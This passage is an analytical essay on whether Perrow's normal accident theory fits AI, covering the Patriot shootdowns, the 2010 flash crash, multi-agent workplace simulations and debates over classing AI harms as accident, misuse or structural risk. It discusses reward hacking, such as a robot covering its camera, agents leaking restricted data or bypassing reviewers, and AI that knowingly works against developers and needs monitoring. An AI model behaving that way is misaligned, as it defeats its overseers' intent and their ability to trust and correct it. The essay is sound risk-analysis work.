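On March 24, a battery mistook a British Tornado for a missile that homes in on radar. A separate system should have identified the aircraft as friendly but failed to. The battery needed a person's approval to fire, and the operator accepted the computer's identification. Three safeguards had failed together, and the crew died. Yet a Defense Science Board task force found that the identification system had performed just as poorly in many training exercises, and it was puzzled that nobody had been determined enough to fix it. Anyone who knew this could have described the sequence in advance, so the shootdown looks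 more like a component failure accident with organizational causes than a system accident.

After that, crews kept their batteries on standby. On April 2, a battery detected a ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The operator brought the battery to "ready" to prepare for an attack, but in automatic mode, which was on, "ready" amounted to an order to fire. The battery fired a missile that hit a US Navy fighter and killed the pilot. Investigators still don't know why the missile homed in on that plane. In this case the interactions do seem to have surprised everyone, and the standby rule, which was meant as a precaution, contributed to the accident.

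*Machine Failing* (2024) argues that research on military software is too narrow in scope, whether it follows Perrow or the high reliability school. The paper looks for causes in how armed forces acquire and develop software. The Tornado case supports this approach, because the decision not to fix the identification system came long before any operator was at a console.

Several of these writers also mistakenly cite disasters that Perrow excluded from his theory, which makes the inevitability claim look better supported than it is. Scharre counts *Challenger* and Fukushima as normal accidents and says that the organizations involved were not "sloppy or lazy," whereas Perrow blamed management for both. Maas cites Perrow's 1984 book for the losses of *Challenger* in 1986 and *Columbia* in 2003. Bianchi and colleagues write that Chernobyl unfolded much as Perrow had outlined. Only Critch and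 Krueger point out that he did not count Bhopal, *Challenger* and Chernobyl as normal accidents.

### Opaque networks and interacting parts

Maas treats an opaque neural network as a complex system, as do Bianchi and colleagues. Maas includes "black-boxed" processing units in his description of complexity. Bianchi and colleagues cite GPT-3, a 2020 language model with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), whose workings are very hard to understand.

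Perrow uses "complexity" to describe how parts affect one another, and a system accident requires several failures. A single parameter can't fail in any ordinary sense, because nobody decided what it should do. Bianchi and colleagues mention a translation system that turned "Good morning" into "Attack them," which led to an innocent man's arrest. An investigator would find one component that gave one wrong answer. The answer did harm because people acted on it, and the number of parameters doesn't explain why they did.

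A system can contain an opaque part without being complex in Perrow's sense. For example, a neural network that sorts holiday photographs may be impossible to understand but affect only the album. Conversely, several short programs can interact in ways that surprise all their owners, even if each owner understands every line of his own program.

Opacity and complexity can change in opposite directions, as in machine translation. Older translation programs worked in several steps, and engineers could check the result of each one. A modern system is usually a single network. Bianchi and colleagues consider this an increase in complexity, because the checks are gone and the output is "inscrutable." By Perrow's criteria the change is mixed, because the system has fewer separate parts whose failures could combine, but people have less information about what is going wrong inside it.

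Perrow included indirect information and poorly understood processes among the things that make interactions complex, and an opaque network brings both into any system that contains it. This seems to be the best defense of Maas, who also applies the theory to "assemblages" of sensors, algorithms and human operators, not to a network on its own. He also points out that people will get little warning from a near miss in an opaque system if they can't tell what one would look like. So opacity can make a connected system more complex, but it does not turn a lone model into a system of interacting parts.

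One could try to find such parts inside the network. Williams and Yampolskiy quote Perrow's admission that people could "argue interminably" about where one part ends and another begins, and they advise repeating the analysis with different boundaries. An analyst could therefore treat groups of neurons as components and look for failures that interact. But the analyst would first have to say what each group was supposed to do, and neither Maas nor Bianchi and colleagues attempt this. Identifying what each part should do is easier in software that engineers divided into modules themselves, like Uber's in Tempe.

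Maas also uses "common-mode failure" loosely, for cases where nobody can tell which component caused an error, whereas Perrow used it for parts that fail together. Copies of the same software are a clear example of Perrow's meaning in AI. Scharre warns that if one autonomous weapon has a flaw, every weapon of that type has it, and large numbers could fail at once.

### From unexpected to inevitable

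Williams and Yampolskiy estimated that a robot vacuum cleaner could do a few hundred dollars' worth of damage, even if someone malicious took control of it. They later added a footnote about a similar robot that had become tangled in the hair of a person sleeping on the floor, whom paramedics had to free. They had not expected this kind of accident. But it involved one robot and no combination of failures, so it was not a system accident and is not evidence that system accidents are inevitable.

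The argument that such accidents are inevitable because AI systems fail unexpectedly needs at least two more premises. The first is that failures of separate parts of the system in question can combine too quickly for people to intervene. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) recognizes this when it notes that applying Perrow to a particular AI deployment "requires an account of the relevant interactions." The second is that the risk does not fall fast enough with experience, which Perrow's own argument also requires.

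Maas skips the first premise when he moves from "recurring errors in AI systems" to inevitability, since errors can recur without combining. He partly supplies it elsewhere. He says that the risk is smaller where people act slowly on an AI's output, as courts do with software that informs sentencing, and where everyone involved wants safety, as in health care. Neither condition holds on a battlefield or in cyberspace. His best reply would be to limit the claim to networked systems that act fast and compete with one another, which would be much easier to defend than the conclusion he states.

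Scharre instead argues from the number of opportunities for an accident. With 60 Patriot batteries in Iraq and 41,000 allied aircraft sorties, the batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If there were two million such occasions, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a shootdown, the expected number of shootdowns would be two, and the chance of having none would be about 14 percent.

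This is a sound argument that rare accidents will happen, but it doesn't depend on complexity or coupling, and the same arithmetic applies to a simple part like a brake cable. It therefore can't show that the accidents will be system accidents, or that better parts wouldn't prevent them. The Army did correct the problems behind both shootdowns, which presumably lowered the risk for later campaigns.

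Scharre could reply that his advice doesn't depend on the distinction. He measures the danger of a system by how much damage it can do after it starts to fail and before someone corrects it. The Patriot crews stopped firing once they realized something was wrong. A battery that nobody could halt might have kept shooting down friendly aircraft until it ran out of missiles. Keeping a person able to intervene is sensible whether the failure comes from a strange interaction or a bad part.

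Williams and Yampolskiy are the most careful about how long an accident may take to happen. They write that any tightly coupled system with complex interactions will inevitably have a system accident, but they also cite an analysis by Shrivastava and colleagues that says "inevitability is immaterial for practical purposes," since the accident may take far longer to happen than the system will be in use. By contrast, Barkett and colleagues credit Perrow with the view that catastrophic failure is a "structural inevitability," though Perrow's own phrase, which Scharre quotes, was "potential catastrophes."

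Perrow's claim that accidents are inevitable fits a single model with a wrong objective even less well. The box-moving robot will break a vase every time one is in its path. This is more certain than the accidents Perrow describes because it requires no coincidence, but this particular accident stops once the designers correct the reward.

Someone could still argue that correcting one reward leaves countless other breakable things unmentioned, and that this makes accidents inevitable, as endless combinations of failures did in Perrow's theory. Bianchi and colleagues come close to making this argument. They add two properties to Perrow's pair, incompleteness and availability. Incompleteness means that developers train models on only part of the world and accept them once they work well enough on a test. Availability means that almost anyone can obtain and run a model.

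These additions support their conclusion better than Perrow's properties do. They say in their introduction that AI systems fulfill "exactly the criteria" he set out, but a few pages later they write that current AI models are not tightly coupled, and their chart puts only future models in the dangerous corner. Incomplete models in very wide use will certainly cause some accidents. Most of these would be accidents in the machine learning sense, and better training and testing could reduce them.

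### The flash crash

The strongest candidate for a system accident in software is the stock market crash of May 6, 2010. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies' shares, lost nearly 10 percent of its value within minutes.

According to the official report by the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which Scharre summarizes, the crash began when an automated program carried out a large sale in 20 minutes instead of the usual several hours. High-frequency trading programs, which buy and sell faster than people can, then interacted with it and drove prices down. The selling program's users could have set it to take price and time into account, but they didn't. It is unclear whether they lacked training, misunderstood the program or simply made a mistake.

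Later findings complicated this account. In April 2015, the US Justice Department charged a London trader with using algorithms to manipulate the market. The head of enforcement at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission said that his conduct was "at least significantly responsible" for an order imbalance that helped cause the crash. Independent researchers have pointed to a combination of factors. According to Scharre, the analyses agree at least that automated trading made the crash worse.

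The crash fits Perrow's theory well in several respects. It spread faster than people could respond, and nobody could have tested the algorithms together beforehand because competing firms keep them secret from one another. That secrecy would hide how the programs interact even if each one were easy to understand. The official explanation doesn't depend on neural networks.

It is less clear how many components failed. Perrow would count the missing limits on price and time as a design failure. The high-frequency programs may have done exactly what their owners wanted, in which case the crash is closer to Leveson's accidents, in which a system fails even though its parts work. The alleged manipulation would rule out calling the crash a normal accident only under Perrow's 2012 description, in which everyone tries hard to be safe.

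The selling program also had a flaw of the kind that machine learning researchers study. Its instructions omitted something important, like the reward that left out the vase. The flaw led to a market crash because of everything the program was connected to. A better specification for the program might have prevented this crash, but it would have done little to change those connections.

To loosen the coupling, regulators introduced "circuit breakers," which halt trading when prices drop too quickly. On one day in August 2015, more than 1,000 of them tripped. That could mean that dangerous interactions were still common, that the breakers were containing them, or both. Scharre worries about weapons because a war has no regulator who can call a halt.

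Companies may soon face a similar problem with AI agents that deal with other companies' agents. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn of failures between agents "that no single organisation's controls can reach." A firm can change its own agents, but not other parties' agents that they meet on the open internet.

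### Teams of models

When Bianchi and colleagues wrote, few systems connected several models. Companies now divide work among AI agents, so Perrow's theory can be applied with the agents as components.

*Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025) argues that models that behave well individually can do harm together. It separates opacity from the pattern of connections between models, which the writers on normal accidents mostly did not do. It also proposes measuring how long an error takes to reach half the agents, which would quantify something like tight coupling, but it includes no experiments. Its central hypothesis is that perfect behavior by each model can't prevent collective failure when feedback, connections and group incentives "dominate behavior." This is close to true by definition, and it leaves open how often those forces dominate.

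In *EAIR*, Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026) built five simulated workplaces, each with a rule that the agents had to keep collectively. They ran the simulations 1,158 times in total, with ten models in each workplace.

| What the agents did | What went wrong | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Several service agents paid a customer compensation | Payments within each agent's limit exceeded the company's cap | 47 of 60 runs |
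| A reviewer looked for the cause of an incident | The reviewer got it wrong after a vice president with power over the reviewer blamed a vendor | 45 of 120 runs |
| Agents passed on notes about a discount | The final email misstated whether the discount had been submitted or approved | 38 of 150 runs |
| An agent asked a specialist for information on someone's behalf | The person received restricted information | 70 of 90 runs |
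| Agents chose a reviewer for a contract | They bypassed the one with the necessary evidence | 149 of 240 runs |

Little has to go wrong in the first case. Suppose the cap is $40 and each agent may pay $15 without asking. A third $15 payment breaks the cap, although every agent has stayed within its own limit. The agents could have looked up earlier payments, but they did so less often under stronger pressure to perform.

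These are real failures of interaction, but few of them would surprise the designers Perrow describes. The researchers chose the risks in advance and built each workplace so that the failure could occur. Anyone could have foreseen the compensation problem with simple addition. It resembles the accidents Leveson attributes to missing constraints more than it resembles a system accident. Nobody lost any money because it happened in a simulation.

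The experiments are more informative about coupling. In the discount workflow, incorrect information appeared during a handoff in 96 cases, and later steps caught 60 of them before the customer saw anything. In the workflow with restricted information, the agent in the middle passed on 70 of the specialist's 73 improper disclosures. The specialist could have asked what the requester was allowed to see, but didn't in any of the 90 runs. In the contract workflow, the error reached approval in only 6 of the 240 runs. Errors spread readily in some arrangements of agents and mostly stopped before the end in others, which is a good reason to measure coupling case by case instead of assuming that AI systems in general are tightly coupled.

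Of the changes that Ma and colleagues tried in the contract workflow, removing the time pressure gave the largest combined improvement in choosing the right reviewer and finding the crucial problem. Perrow would have expected this improvement, because removing time pressure adds slack.

No single model was safest in all five workplaces. A model's ranking on one risk only weakly predicted its ranking on another, with an average correlation of 0.36. A company therefore can't solve the problem just by picking the model with the best overall reputation.

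The workflow can often be repaired, though. Ma and colleagues used AI agents to diagnose the failures and change the rules, for example by making the requester's permissions travel with the request. In 100 new runs, 20 in each workplace and all with the same set of models, the targeted failure occurred only three times. The auditing agent also reported 30 other findings in those runs. The repairs may not have caused these, since the agent had also found extra problems in many unrepaired runs, so they don't clearly support Perrow's view that safeguards create new problems.

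### Whether more agents help

Engineers usually deal with unreliable parts by adding redundancy. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, tested this approach by having three language models read images of European Chemicals Agency pages and list the official hazard statements for a substance. They asked each model about nine substances, ten times each. A voting program then kept every statement that appeared in a majority of the available answers.

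None of the three models made errors on the two substances with a single hazard statement. On the other seven, the best model made no errors in 70 runs, the middle one failed in 7 of 69, and the weakest failed in 30 of 70. The vote failed in 1 of 70, which was far better than the weakest model and better than the middle one, but not clearly better than the best model alone.

The reason is that two weaker models can outvote a good one. Let *F* be the chance that at least two models fail on the same question and *V* the chance that the voting program itself fails. If any two failures spoil the result, the chance that the whole system fails is:

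*S = V + (1 − V)F*

If the models fail independently at the rates observed for these seven substances, *F* is about 0.10 × 0.43, or 4.3 percent. Even with a perfect voting program, the system is less reliable than the best model, which never fails under this assumption. If the voting program fails on 5 percent of questions, *S* rises to about 9 percent, and the system loses most of its advantage over the middle model. Adding more models cannot bring *S* below *V*.

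The voting did better in practice than this calculation suggests. If the two weaker models' errors were independent, we would expect both to fail in about three runs, but this never happened. That is weak evidence that their errors are unrelated or complementary, because the errors came in clusters. The middle model failed on one substance and the weakest on three others. With seven substances, there is a four in seven chance of no overlap even if the failures fall at random. Nine hand-picked substances are also too few to settle how these models would compare elsewhere.

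The one failed vote is the most interesting result for Perrow's theory. A server error lost one model's answer about acetone, so a hazard statement had to appear in both remaining answers to win a majority. One answer omitted a statement, and the vote dropped it. Neither the lost answer nor the omission would have caused the error alone. Tunctürk and colleagues had not included voting with two answers in their model of how the system could fail. Perrow would call one incomplete list an incident at most, but it came about much as the accidents he describes do, through two small failures and a safeguard that behaved differently when part of it was missing.

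## Accident as the opposite of misuse

Writers who borrow from Perrow have a theory of accidents in mind, but in much of the discussion about AI, "accident" is only a label for harm that nobody intended. Its opposite is misuse, which is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system. Unintended harm can count as an accident whether it comes from a robot with a badly chosen reward, a market crash or a company that skipped its tests. The label doesn't identify the cause, but people still draw conclusions from it about who could have foreseen the harm and who is to blame.

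### Where the pair came from

The contrast between accident and misuse predates "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016). Open Philanthropy, an American funder, had already warned of "intentional misuse or catastrophic accidents" in an early write-up, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Its examples of misuse were AI as a weapon and as a tool of social control. Its example of an accident was an extremely powerful AI whose values conflict with humanity's. Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, who later wrote "Concrete Problems" with four others, were scientific advisers to Open Philanthropy.

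The write-up already included a danger that is hard to classify as either accident or misuse. If one country expects another to hand much of its military strategy to AI, that expectation alone could upset nuclear deterrence. Amodei thought this might be among the most serious and least studied risks of advanced AI. The write-up discusses it alongside surveillance and cyberattacks, although it could happen without anyone misusing AI.

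In May 2016 Holden Karnofsky added a third category, "other risks," to misuse and accident risks in a longer post also called *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He attributed accident risks to badly specified goals, systems that failed to notice a change of context, and other technical problems. That is close to what Amodei and his co-authors published a month later. The "other risks" came from the widespread use of AI, such as lost jobs and greater inequality. Karnofsky expected his organization to work less on these because they would probably develop gradually, cause less extreme damage and get more attention from other people. This is a reasonable way to choose projects, but a reader who remembered only the two priorities could mistake them for a complete list of risks.

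When the paper by Amodei and colleagues came out, Karnofsky recommended it as an outline of five technical problems "related to accident risk." He also disclosed that four of its authors were friends and advisers of the funder. The paper treated "abuse" as one of several related topics, not as the opposite of an accident.

The funder soon changed its own vocabulary. In a 2017 talk, *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, its program officer for AI, Daniel Dewey, divided the subject into misalignment risks, which concern whether AI systems will reliably do what people want, and strategic risks, which concern how influential actors will react to advanced AI. The division into accident and misuse spread elsewhere. In 2019 two political scientists described it as a prevailing approach in the field, but they thought it left out too much.

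### The slope and the avalanche

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, define accident risk as harm from AI systems that behave in unintended ways, and misuse risk as harm from people who use AI unethically, especially with malicious intent. They object that both ideas focus on the last step before the harm, and therefore on a careless engineer or a malicious user. They would rather examine the earlier conditions that made the harm likely. They compare this to asking how a slope became steep enough for an avalanche rather than what set it off, since on a steep enough slope something else would soon have done so.

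Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. According to one prominent interpretation, interlocking timetables forced a government to mobilize its army quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a war. Many historians attribute that war largely to defensive decisions and uncertainty, and they still debate how much the railways mattered. But the trains worked as intended and nobody misused them, so neither "accident" nor "misuse" describes their part in the war.

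Zwetsloot and Dafoe call this a structural perspective, and they apply it in two directions. In one, AI changes the situation people are in. For example, if AI helps a country track its rival's missile submarines, the rival may fear losing its ability to retaliate and feel pressure to strike first in a crisis, which could start a war that involves no AI.

The situation in turn changes how people build and use AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote the American defense official Bob Work, who thought the United States would turn to autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage from the weapons' speed. An official in that position can fully understand the risk of accidents and still accept it.

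According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the Uber car that crashed in Tempe detected the victim early enough to stop, but engineers had turned off the emergency brake because an oversensitive one would make the car look bad compared with competitors' cars. The staff also wanted to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. The NTSB's full report, published later that year, confirmed that Uber had restricted emergency braking but also found serious faults in how the software tracked the victim, so the technical explanation that Zwetsloot and Dafoe set aside was partly right.

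### Incentives instead of failures

A system accident, in Perrow's sense, requires several failures that interact in a way nobody anticipated, whereas a structural risk can arise without any failure or surprise. The two are easy to confuse because both ideas shift attention away from the person at the controls, and because the railway timetables sound like an example of tight coupling.

Suppose two companies have similar products and each can either spend six months on testing or release at once. The table gives hypothetical profits in millions of dollars, with company A's first:

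| | B tests | B releases at once |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A releases at once | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B tests, A earns 3 by testing and 4 by releasing at once. If B releases at once, A earns 1 by testing and 2 by releasing at once. B faces the same payoffs, so both release untested products and earn 2 each, although each would have earned 3 if both had tested. Nothing has broken, and either company could have drawn up the table of payoffs in advance.

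A change in one place also affects the two kinds of risk differently. Suppose a system accident needs four independent failures, each with a probability of 1 in 10. The chance that they coincide is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000, and preventing any one of them prevents this accident altogether. Now suppose that four careless companies each have a 1 in 10 chance of releasing something disastrous. The chance of at least one disaster is:

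*P = 1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34 percent*

If one company reforms completely, the chance falls only to about 27 percent. If its impatient customers then move to a new and equally careless rival, the chance returns to 34 percent. Zwetsloot and Dafoe mean this kind of situation when they write that a change in one agent's behavior would leave the level of risk much the same.

Perrow wants simpler designs with more slack because nobody knows beforehand which failures will combine. With structural risk, the competitors may all know what is wrong but be unable to fix it alone, so they need a rule that binds all of them, such as a liability law or a treaty. Zwetsloot and Dafoe think this remedy is much harder to apply between countries, which have no common authority above them.

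An event can be an accident and also have structural causes. Competition, for example, may lead a company to remove the slack that would have contained a failure. *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) likewise treats accidents and misuse as the more immediate risks, influenced by larger social and technical forces.

### Krueger's argument

In January 2023 the AI researcher David Krueger, who had written with Andrew Critch about AI and human survival, attacked the pair in a short online post. Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, is concerned with existential risk ("x-risk"), the danger of human extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe. His argument against "accident" has two premises and a conclusion:

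1. "Accident" suggests an effect that nobody could have predicted.
2. The risk of catastrophe from AI is obvious. Developers should know better, and some of them almost certainly do. Good intentions are no excuse, and neither is failing to predict the particular way in which things went wrong.
3. Therefore, people who call this "accident risk" absolve the developers of responsibility.

Krueger does not think "misuse" is any better, because almost nobody wants to destroy the world. He thinks most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk to everyone for a large personal benefit. He expects companies to deploy AI recklessly if it is not regulated, as they would any technology whose harms could fall heavily on other people. He compares the problem to climate change and thinks the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural.

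He describes misuse as if it meant developers with evil purposes, but most writers mean users with evil purposes. This doesn't affect his argument much, because a reckless developer is neither malicious nor merely unlucky under either description.

*How members of the public interpret the word accident* (Girasek, 1999) reports a telephone survey of 943 randomly selected American adults that bears on the first premise. Seventy-one percent thought that accidents could not be predicted, which supports Krueger. But 83 percent associated the word with preventability, and only 26 percent felt that fate controlled accidents. If the 71 and 83 percent figures both come from the full sample, at least 54 percent of respondents (71 + 83 − 100) must have thought that accidents are both unpredictable and preventable.

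That combination of views is sensible, because a driver can't predict the day of a crash but can get enough sleep before every trip. Krueger's second premise has the same form. He thinks developers can foresee a catastrophe without foreseeing the particular failure that leads to it. If people can call an event unpredictable and still expect someone to prevent it, his conclusion doesn't follow from his premises. But the survey is only indirect evidence, because it was about the word in general, not about AI, and thinking that someone could have prevented a harm is not quite the same as blaming them for it.

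### What the critics said

Several people who replied to Krueger understood "accident" differently. To John Wentworth, it usually meant a "painfully obvious risk that was not actually mitigated," because that is how industrial accidents tend to happen. The months of ignored memos before Three Mile Island and the years of damaged seals before *Challenger* support his view. Erich Grunewald noted that people in aviation always call such losses accidents, and recalled that Leveson defines an accident as an unplanned and undesired loss.

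Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and also blame Boeing for them. He thought the word "structural" was more likely to excuse a company, since it suggests that the situation was at fault and no particular person or organization did wrong. This objection applies Krueger's own complaint to the word he prefers. Krueger called it a good point but still thought "structural" was often more accurate. He worried that talk of accidents would lead people to think developers only needed to be more careful, when incentives would keep pushing them to be less careful.

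Sebastian Farquhar thought Wentworth and Krueger might not really disagree. Wentworth could be describing obvious harms without negligence, while Krueger was describing negligent but unintended harms, which would fall between accident and misuse. The law already has names for such harms. The driver in the Virginia bus crash, for example, was guilty of involuntary manslaughter.

Steven Byrnes wanted to use "accident" for any bad outcome that follows when an AI does things its designers never wanted, even if the designers had been reckless. He thought it natural to say that someone who drove with his eyes closed on a dare had "accidentally" gone through the front door of an IKEA, and he pointed out that the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island had assigned plenty of blame. He needed some word to distinguish these outcomes from misuse because newcomers kept assuming that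 an AI catastrophe meant bad people deliberately using AI to cause harm, even after he had repeatedly told them he meant something else.

Olivier Coutu replied that road safety specialists were giving up the word "accident". To him it sounded like something said by a child who carelessly breaks a vase and doesn't want to be blamed. Byrnes thought the parents would probably say "you should have been more careful," which accepts that it was an accident but still blames the child.

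Another commenter, Evan Murphy, suggested "recklessness" or "gross negligence" instead. Rob Bensinger predicted that this would backfire, because researchers wouldn't feel reckless at work and would conclude that the warning wasn't about them. His own complaint about "accident" was that it sounds minor, and suits a broken plate better than the destruction of a universe. The word's breadth had helped "Concrete Problems" appeal to people with very different worries, but it also made the worst outcomes sound minor.

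Krueger later clarified in his post that he objected mainly to treating "accident" and "misuse" as a dichotomy, not to either word. He thought the distinction had probably been a useful simplification in "Concrete Problems." Byrnes agreed that the dichotomy was bad and gave an example in which two countries are at war, each side's generals tell their AI to win, and everyone dies in the crossfire. Each AI did what its generals wanted, so Byrnes would not call this an accident, but he would not necessarily call it misuse either. Krueger replied that the AIs' designers would hardly have intended that outcome, and that intentions are perhaps best understood as "incomplete specifications." The war resembles the robot and the vase because the generals told their AIs to win but did not specify that people should survive.

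Krueger is right to criticize the dichotomy between accident and misuse, and even Byrnes, who argued with him the longest, agreed on that. Krueger's case against the word "accident" is weaker, because engineers, investigators and courts have long assigned blame for accidents. His estimate that most of the risk is structural is also hard to interpret. If structure is a perspective, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe call it, then the categories overlap and their shares need not add up to 100 percent. For example, out of 100 possible catastrophes, 90 could involve an AI that did something its designers never wanted, and 80 could involve competitive pressure.

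### A journal bans the word

Doctors had the same argument two decades earlier. In *BMJ bans "accidents"*, Davis and Pless (2001) announced that the British medical journal would stop using the word "accident" inappropriately, because people often take it to mean a chance event or an act of God. They wrote that most injuries are predictable and preventable. The word had appeared in 1,559 of the journal's articles over the previous five years.

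Under the ban, editors could still use their judgment, and authors could keep the word when they referred to the official classification of diseases. Davis and Pless conceded that earthquakes, lightning and avalanches may seem unpreventable, but added that people can often stay away from dangerous places. They proposed "crash" for cars, "unintentional overdose" for drugs and "medical error" for hospitals. They found no general replacement that also covered lucky escapes, and they invited readers to improve on "injident."

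The editors and Krueger both think the word "accident" makes harm sound unpredictable. The editors feared that people would stop trying to prevent injuries, while Krueger fears that developers will escape blame. The editors also reported Girasek's concern that slogans against the word could encourage people to blame the victims. California's transport department, Caltrans (2025), recommends "crash" in a flyer for the sake of both prevention and accountability.

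Two weeks after the ban, *Politically correct—or just plain kooky?* (2001) reported a flood of responses accusing the journal of political correctness. In the BMJ's *NYPD joins in banning the A word* (2013), Pless recalled that many editors had generally neglected the policy. A sister journal, *Injury Prevention*, has kept the ban, with exceptions.

The ban probably didn't change anyone's mind about prevention. Girasek (2023) reviewed eleven studies from seven countries in *Does Scientific Evidence Support a Ban on Using the Word "Accident"?* In these studies, between 56 and 89 percent of people considered the events preventable, even though the researchers had used the word "accident." Two of the studies swapped "accident" for "injury" and found no difference. Girasek concluded that the campaign against the word rests more on conviction than on evidence. Krueger would need a study of whether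 the word changes how much people blame a company.

Davis and Pless also recommended classifying injuries by mechanism and, separately, by intent, which seems more useful for AI than a ban on the word "accident". The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention use this system. The mechanism might be a poisoning or a fall, and either can be unintentional, self-inflicted, inflicted by someone else, or of undetermined intent. With a similar grid for AI, an investigator could record that nobody intended a harm without deciding whether anyone should have foreseen it. Krueger himself suggested that "unintentional" would be a better word in most cases. The category for undetermined intent would also help, since Anthropic changed its diagnosis of its own security incidents within about a month. But the grid would not record incentives, so it would not satisfy Zwetsloot and Dafoe.

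### Four ways to divide it

Recent classifications mostly avoid using "accident" for everything unintended. To compare them, suppose the cleaning robot that covers its camera works in a hospital ward, and an infection spreads there. The manufacturer's rules require an engineer to watch the robot during its first week on the ward, but nobody does. Covering the camera is reward hacking, and leaving the robot unwatched is a failure to follow a safety procedure.

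Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, sort dangers by their causes. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, group them by the countermeasures they need. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has chapters on malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, records events by whether they did harm. The two halves of the hospital case would probably fall as follows:

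| | The covered camera | The missing engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Rogue AIs | Organizational risks |
| Shah and colleagues | Misalignment or mistake, depending on what the robot knows | No clear place |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Malfunctions | A matter for the chapter on risk management |
| OECD | Part of an incident | Part of the same incident |

#### Organizational risks and rogue AIs

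Hendrycks and colleagues divide AI risks into four categories by cause: malicious use (intentional), AI races (structural), organizational risks (accidental) and rogue AIs (internal). They therefore treat accidents as an organizational problem, and their section on them draws on Perrow, Reason's Swiss cheese model and the high reliability school. This brings into AI safety much of the literature that "Concrete Problems" had left out. Readers who studied only reward hacking would not learn to check for organizational failures such as an engineer's absence.

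Hendrycks and colleagues draw an odd boundary between bad rewards. Researchers at OpenAI once reversed the sign of a reward by mistake while cleaning up code, and overnight the model learned to write hateful and sexually explicit text. Hendrycks and colleagues class this as an organizational accident, but they put reward hacking, which they call proxy gaming, under rogue AIs. One of their examples of proxy gaming is the medical program that used past costs to measure illness. They therefore treat choosing the wrong measure as a step toward a rogue AI, although nobody would describe that program as having gone rogue. In the 2016 sense, both the wrong sign and the wrong measure are machine learning accidents.

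The section on accidents also has the tone that Krueger objected to, since Hendrycks and colleagues conclude there that accidents are "unpredictable and hard to avoid." They use *Challenger* to show that disasters happen even when competitive pressure is low. The race with the Soviet Union had eased by 1986, but Vaughan found that cost and schedule pressure had shaped the shuttle program from the start. Later in the section, Hendrycks and colleagues blame a culture that put the pace of launches ahead of safety. Organizational and structural causes are hard to separate in this case, and they say elsewhere that races can make organizations less safe.

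#### Misalignment and mistakes

Shah and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, replace "accident" with "misalignment", where the AI knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, and "mistakes", where it doesn't know that its outputs will lead to harm the developer didn't intend. In their example of a mistake, an AI running a power grid overloads a transmission line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance, which causes a power outage. Their other two areas are misuse and structural risks. Several participants in the 2023 debate, including Shah and Farquhar, co-wrote the paper, as did Dafoe.

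The distinction affects which safeguards developers need. If an AI knowingly works against them, they have to treat it as an untrusted insider, monitoring it and restricting its access. If it merely makes mistakes, ordinary safety engineering such as testing should help a great deal. Shah and colleagues write that their areas overlap and don't cover everything, which avoids the false dichotomy that Krueger complained about.

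The distinction is harder to apply to the hospital robot. The robot that breaks a vase probably makes a mistake, because it doesn't know that anyone cares about the vase. The robot with the covered camera may have learned that its designers want a clean ward, or only that a dark picture earns points. Shah and colleagues use "know" very broadly, to include an "instinctive" bias picked up in training, which brings many cases of reward hacking closer to misalignment. Investigators still have to establish what a model knew, which took Anthropic months of experiments and left doubts.

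The missing engineer has no obvious place in this scheme. Shah and colleagues define structural risks as harms that nobody could have prevented just by changing one person's behavior, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls. One engineer turning up for work might have stopped the infection, so the infection was not structural by this definition. It would have been closer to structural if competition had left every manufacturer in the industry short of engineers.

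The paper does not discuss mistakes further, on the grounds that they are expected to cause severe harm much less often than misuse or misalignment. It defines severe harm as harm to humanity as a whole, and acknowledges that this high bar partly explains why human mistakes have so rarely been severe. Perrow would have been less confident in standard safety engineering, because he thought safeguards create new ways for things to go wrong.

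Misalignment has also replaced accident as the term contrasted with misuse. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that there is a tradeoff between the two risks, because many current techniques for aligning AI plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. Presumably this is because a system that reliably does what people want will also do it for people who want something terrible. Contrasting misuse with accident made this conflict hard to see, since preventing accidents sounds like something that could only help.

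#### Malfunctions, incidents and hazards

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides malfunctions into reliability challenges and loss of control. "Malfunction" has an advantage over "accident" because it doesn't suggest that the harm was unforeseeable or that nobody was at fault. But it does suggest that something broke, and the robot with the covered camera works exactly as its reward function specifies. Leveson's examples of harm in systems whose parts all work would fit the heading badly for the same reason.

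Its sections on systemic risks cover jobs and human autonomy, so they are closer to Karnofsky's "other risks" than to the arms races that Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe. Institutional challenges appear in the chapter on risk management, so the missing engineer counts as a weakness in the response to danger rather than as a danger. This arrangement is tidy, but a reader looking for sources of harm could skip the people who build and test the systems.

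The OECD defines an incident as an event that did harm and a hazard as one that could plausibly have done harm, so neither term depends on intent. The hospital infection is an incident whether or not the robot knew what it was doing or the manufacturer was negligent. If nobody had been infected, the unsupervised robot with its covered camera would arguably have been a hazard. Leveson defines "hazard" differently, and the American aviation rule defines "incident" differently, so people who move between these fields have to check the definitions.

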